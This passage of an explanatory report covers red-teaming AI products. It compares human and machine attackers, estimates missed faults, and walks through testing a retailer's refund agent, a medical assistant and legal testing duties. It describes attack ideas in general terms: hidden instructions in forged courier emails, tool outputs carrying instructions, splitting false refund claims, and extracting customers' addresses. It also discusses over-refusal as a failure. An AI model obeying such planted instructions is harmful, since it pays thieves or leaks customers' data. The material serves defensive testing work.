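The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the product has 200 faults, of which 25 are easy to find and 175 are hard. People find 20 of the easy faults and 20 of the hard ones, while machines find all 25 easy faults and 35 hard ones. If the two sides search independently, they share the 20 easy faults and about 4 of the hard ones. People have again found 40 faults and machines 60, with 24 in common, so the estimate is again 100, half the true number. The estimate is too low because easy faults tend to turn up on both lists, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

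Real testers' success rates do vary this much from one fault to the next. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, in which 217 people solved at least one. About 98% of them solved the easiest challenge and 34% the hardest. If a product had 50 faults as easy as the first and 50 as hard as the last, two such testers would each find about 66 faults, and about 54 of these would be the same. The estimate would then be 81 faults instead of the true 100. A manager should therefore read the result as "at least this many", provided that both sides tested the same parts of the product. If the specialists tested only the chat window and the program only the mailbox, they would find almost no faults in common, and the estimate would be far too high.

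The 16 faults that only people found don't yet prove that people find a different kind of fault, because a second run of the same program would also find some new ones. If the second run found 60 faults, 45 of them already on the first run's list, it would add 15, almost as many as the people did and probably for much less money. Jain and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem, since part of the gain from adding different attacking models came from the extra battles. Testers need to compare the overlap between people and machines with the overlap between two runs of the same machine, and ideally between two teams of people.

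Testers also have to decide when two attacks expose the same fault. People and machines will share almost no faults if every different wording counts as a new one, and nearly all if testers use broad labels, such as the 27 strategies in the contest. It is better to count faults by their cause, because that is what the retailer will repair. Ten emails that all exploit the agent's trust in a courier's name count as one fault, and a returns form that lets a stranger change the delivery address counts as another.

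### People supply ideas and machines vary them

If people and machines are good at different things, they may do better together than separately. A common suggestion is that people should invent attacks and programs should try many versions of each. Mulla and colleagues recommend this, although in their data, users who combined the methods solved fewer challenges than those who used only programs. That result may not be strong evidence against the suggestion, because they counted users as combining methods if they had at least one manual and one automated session on the same challenge. Someone who failed by hand for an hour and then ran an unrelated script would count, and hard challenges probably led many people to do that.

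Stronger support comes from the data on techniques that people associate with human creativity. These had a success rate 37.1 percentage points higher when users ran them through a program. The same selection effects apply, so the true gain may be smaller.

In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, one person turned a single idea into 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios, all nearly identical in wording. A program could easily do that kind of rewording. GPT-Red seems suited to the job, because OpenAI finds it easy to steer with a few examples or general advice about strategy.

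A program can find weaknesses in the refund agent by trying many versions of a specialist's idea. Suppose a specialist thinks of splitting one large false claim into several small ones, and any given wording works once in 200 tries. If she tries it five times, she has a 2.5% chance of seeing it work, and she will reasonably drop it if it fails. A program that tries 200 versions has a 63% chance of at least one success, and at two cents each they cost $4. A specialist can also build on what a program finds. If the program repeatedly gets the agent to prepare a payment and then cancel it, she can read those conversations and work out what made the agent cancel.

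A mixed team also has drawbacks. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push for automation with what happened in content moderation, where people remove harmful material from online platforms. It argues that badly designed automation can limit testers' chances to build skill, and that people still have to judge results because the field has no standard measure of success. If the program handles every simple attack, new testers may never get enough practice to think of unusual ones.

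Mixing also distorts the overlap calculation. Once a specialist has given the program her ideas, its list of faults depends on hers, so the two lists share more faults and the estimated total falls. The retailer should therefore have both sides work separately and compare their logs before letting them share ideas.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would have people and machines attack the same frozen copy of a product, with the same goals and the same information about its defences. The organisers would run five groups: two separate teams of people, two separate runs of a machine attacker, and one mixed team. They would assign testers to groups at random, which would remove the main weakness of the Crucible data.

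Each group would get the same budget, say $10,000, because money is the only common unit for an hour of a specialist's time and a thousand queries. The budget would have to cover fees, computing, setting up the program and reading its results. Training the attacker is harder to price. The cost of GPT-Red's training run would exceed any such budget many times over if it were charged to one test, but would add little to each test if OpenAI spread it over thousands. The organisers should publish the result with and without the training cost.

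Each group would log its findings without seeing the others'. Outside judges would then merge duplicates under rules written in advance. These judges would not have built the attackers or know which group made which finding. They would replay each attack perhaps 20 times, since Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed on a second try against the same model. The organisers could also plant 20 known faults of varying difficulty. The share each group found would show how far off the capture-recapture estimate was.

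The most important comparison is between the severe faults a team of people adds to one machine run and those a second machine run adds. If the second run adds as many, a company with another $10,000 should spend it on the machine. If people keep finding severe faults that both runs missed, the company should pay for people as well as the machine. The organisers would need to test several products to be confident, because even on Crucible, where programs did better overall, people did better on five of the 30 challenges.

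The retailer can't afford five groups, but it can ask its specialists to hand in their findings before they see the overnight results, at no cost.

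## Which organisations should test, and how much

The retailer is one of several organisations that could test its refund agent. A developer, such as the retailer's model vendor, trains a model. A builder, such as the retailer, turns someone else's model into a product. A buyer, such as a shop that gets its agent from a software company, installs a finished product.

### What each organisation can test

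| Organisation | What it can test | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model at every stage of training, its internals, its training data, and the safeguards sold with it | What customers will connect the model to, and what limits they will set |
| Builder | A copy of the whole product, with its instructions, filters, tools and permissions | The training data, the thoroughness of the developer's tests, and the timing of model updates |
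| Buyer | The installed product, with the buyer's own accounts, documents and settings, if the contract allows attacks | The model, the builder's code, and the repairs that both suppliers say they have made |

Some tests need access that only the developer has. SC Media, a security news site, points out that testers need to see the training process to check whether someone has planted harmful examples in the training data. A retailer can ask its vendor about these checks but can't repeat them.

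The developer can't test tools it has never seen. Many builders connect models to their software through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol. SC Media recommends checking whether an attacker can make the model use a connected tool beyond its purpose, and whether a tool's output can carry hidden instructions. The vendor can run these checks on sample tools, but not on the retailer's returns form.

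Suppose the vendor finds that hidden instructions in emails work 0.5% of the time, and the retailer then lets its agent change delivery addresses. The model is as easy to fool as before, but a successful attack can now send a customer's parcel to a thief. The vendor would not detect this new risk by rerunning its test. In Jain and colleagues' competition, the same model also resisted attacks much better in some teams' products than in others.

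A buyer has the least access, but it makes decisions that nobody else can test, such as which mailbox the agent reads and which staff can raise the refund limit. It should test those decisions even if the seller has tested the software well. It needs the seller's written permission to do so, because other customers may share the same service. Before signing, it can ask which version the seller tested, what the testers could see, how many attempts they made and how many worked, because a statement that the product "has been red-teamed" gives the buyer very little information. It should also ask for notice before the seller changes the model.

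### How much testing a product needs

The amount of testing should depend on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone can undo it, how easily strangers can reach the product, and what the product can do before a person checks it. Each factor calls for a different kind of testing, so organisations should not combine them into one risk score.

Organisations have reason to hire experts in the relevant field when a product could cause severe or permanent harm, because experts can recognise a dangerous failure that looks harmless. If the product is exposed to strangers, there is reason to make more attempts to break it, which usually means automating them. When a product can act on its own, testers have reason to attack its tools and payment limits directly, as well as the model.

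The refund agent has a mix of these risks. Anyone can write to it, and it can pay $200 on its own. The retailer can recover many wrong payments, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's address. It therefore needs a large run of automated attacks and a direct test of the payment software, while its specialists should concentrate on other customers' data and on false claims.

An internal search tool, which answers employees' questions from company files, needs much less testing. Its worst failure is probably showing someone a colleague's salary or medical note, which can't be undone. But strangers can't reach the tool, employees use it under their own names, and it can't send or change anything. One person could spend a day trying to open restricted files and save the attempts to rerun after each update. The most useful check is to log in as a junior employee and see whether the file store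 itself blocks access to the payroll folder. If the company later lets the tool read incoming email, strangers can plant instructions in their messages, so the company should test the tool again as an exposed product.

An assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines is the hardest of the three to test. A wrong dose can kill, and the patient may act on it before a clinician sees the reply. Most of the danger comes from honest patients who describe their symptoms badly. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000, which is ten errors a month. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 30,000 conversations without an error. At two minutes each, a pharmacist would take 1,000 hours to read them, and automatic judges are unreliable in medicine.

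The hospital could still pay for weeks of testing by pharmacists and doctors, and have a program reword the questions that cause trouble. But it can't afford enough testing to justify letting the assistant give doses unaided. It would do better to have a pharmacist approve every reply that mentions a dose. The remaining replies would then need less testing, because they can do less harm.

### What testing costs

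Published prize funds are an unreliable guide to the cost of hiring testers. Anthropic paid out about $15 for each hour entrants spent on its public classifier challenge, but most of them earned nothing. Dziemian's contest looks cheap for the same reason. A builder can estimate the cost of machine attempts from its vendor's price list, but should get quotes for human testers.

At an invented rate of $100 an hour, the 180 hours of people's time in the retailer's plan would cost $18,000, compared with $792 for the machine attempts. People would account for 96% of the total. Halving the machine run would save $396, while doing without the two specialists would save $6,000.

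A thief's program that takes about $1,000 a night would need 19 nights to steal the nearly $19,000 that this test costs the retailer. If someone checks the refunds every morning, the test doesn't pay for itself by preventing theft alone. It makes more sense if it also prevents a leak of customers' addresses, or if the retailer plans to raise the $200 limit. If the payment software already restricts refunds to the original card and the agent can't open other customers' orders, the retailer could reasonably cut the specialists' time from 60 hours to 20 and save $4,000.

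### What a model comparison can tell a builder

Builders can save some effort by choosing a model that others have already tested. In September 2026, Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, sent 1,849 requests to six models to see whether they would help with cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst performer, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), gave a forbidden reply to 44% of the requests. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

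People wrote the requests, which covered eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies, counting a violation when a reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. Scale's summary calls the model with the 44% violation rate "the leading open-weight model", but it had the most violations, so the figure may not be typical of open models.

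The gap between 44% and 1% is far too large to be chance. But the test used fixed, single messages, so it can't show how the models would hold up against an attacker who adapts. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as an agent that writes and runs code, and having security experts judge what it builds.

A software company that offers a coding assistant to the public should take these figures seriously. They matter much less to the retailer, because Scale measured whether a model would help its user attack someone else. A thief who wants hacking tools can download an open model and doesn't need a shop's chatbot. The retailer needs results on prompt injection for its refund agent, because a model that refuses to write malware may still act on a forged email from a courier.

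A model can also get a low violation rate by refusing too much. Most people who ask AI models for security help are defenders, according to Oathout and colleagues, who count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They grade the request before reading the reply, so that a dangerous answer doesn't make an innocent question look malicious. If a model writes a working scanner, which finds weak points in a system, they rate the finding as medium severity if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. A builder comparing models should ask for both the violation rate and the rate of wrong refusals.

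A builder can still use an open-weight model, running it on its own computers, keeping customers' data in-house and adding its own filters. But the builder then takes over work that the vendor of a hosted model would have done, including testing the filters, and should spend some of what it saves on model fees on that work.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The main legal duties to test fall on companies that develop the most powerful models. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard,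 developers can follow an approved code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that follows neither must show the European Commission that it complies in some other way.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a general-purpose model become its legal provider only in exceptional cases, so they rarely take on a provider's duties.

A separate duty of robustness applies to high-risk AI systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of software that decides university admissions, and tries to connect the duty's legal terms with those of machine-learning research. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, summarises the duty as a requirement that such systems resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance. The attacks it lists include tampering with training data and inputs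 designed to cause mistakes. The duty does not specify who should attack the system to test its resistance.

The EU has postponed that duty, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and change little. The medical assistant will probably fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device, and the refund agent probably isn't high-risk at all.

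From December 2026, the same EU regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but it doesn't stop legitimate red-teaming to check compliance where national law allows it.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law, though SC Media writes that one of the framework's items "requires" evaluation under adversarial conditions suited to the product's setting.

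State laws have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, that July. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the two. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and their heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe how they use outsiders to assess those risks. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit from January 2028. When the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reviewed the Illinois act in July, it found no other US AI law with such a requirement.

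These laws address risks very different from the retailer's problems. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, defines catastrophic risk to cover incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor.

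| Rule | Who must follow it | Human or machine attackers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, with no choice between them | Article 55 itself doesn't require them |
| EU, robustness duty | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Neither specified | Not specified for attack tests, though some systems need an outside conformity check |
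| NIST framework | Nobody; voluntary | No obligation | No obligation |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Neither specified | Developers describe how they use them |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Neither specified | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Neither specified | An independent auditor or evaluator |

None of these rules requires anyone to test with both human and machine attackers, and none requires the retailer to attack its refund agent before launch. The retailer will have to get what it needs from its vendor by contract.

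### Large firms, box-ticking and outside testers

The Illinois and California laws mostly avoid the objection that legal testing duties protect large firms, which can afford the paperwork, from smaller rivals. Both exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the audit and the published framework. The EU also limits fines for mid-sized companies to the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. Small firms may still be affected indirectly, because customers may start to demand similar audits from vendors that can't find or afford an auditor. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have run an audit. The largest developers can hire the best of them first.

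The complaint about box-ticking is harder to answer. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because the state requires disclosure without judging which models are good. Auditors check whether a developer followed its own published protocols, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that must be audited.

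A compliance audit can still find real failures. An auditor who checked whether safeguards were running might have noticed sooner that Anthropic's biological-weapons filter was off on some platforms. The Illinois law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to publish the audit report with redactions, which makes it easier for critics to spot a vague framework. But a company could pass every audit with a model that a skilled attacker can break in an afternoon. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring developers to publish which version was tested, what access the testers had, and how many of their attempts succeeded out of the total.

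An auditor who depends on the developer for money may also go easy on it. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result, but developers still choose and pay their auditors. Under a federal discussion draft that DLA Piper describes, the government would license auditing organisations, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. In the EU, the AI Office can appoint outside experts to examine the systems it supervises directly. A June 2026 executive order lets the US government vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary.

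Whether a smaller company needs outside testers depends mostly on who would suffer from a failure. If the retailer's refund agent pays thieves, the retailer loses its own money, so it has good reason to test honestly. If the agent leaks a customer's address, or a medical assistant gives a wrong dose, the failure harms someone who had no say in the launch, and the company may be tempted to accept a weak test. The retailer can't afford an audit firm, but it could ask another retailer's security staff to try to get customers' addresses out of its agent, and offer to attack theirs in return.
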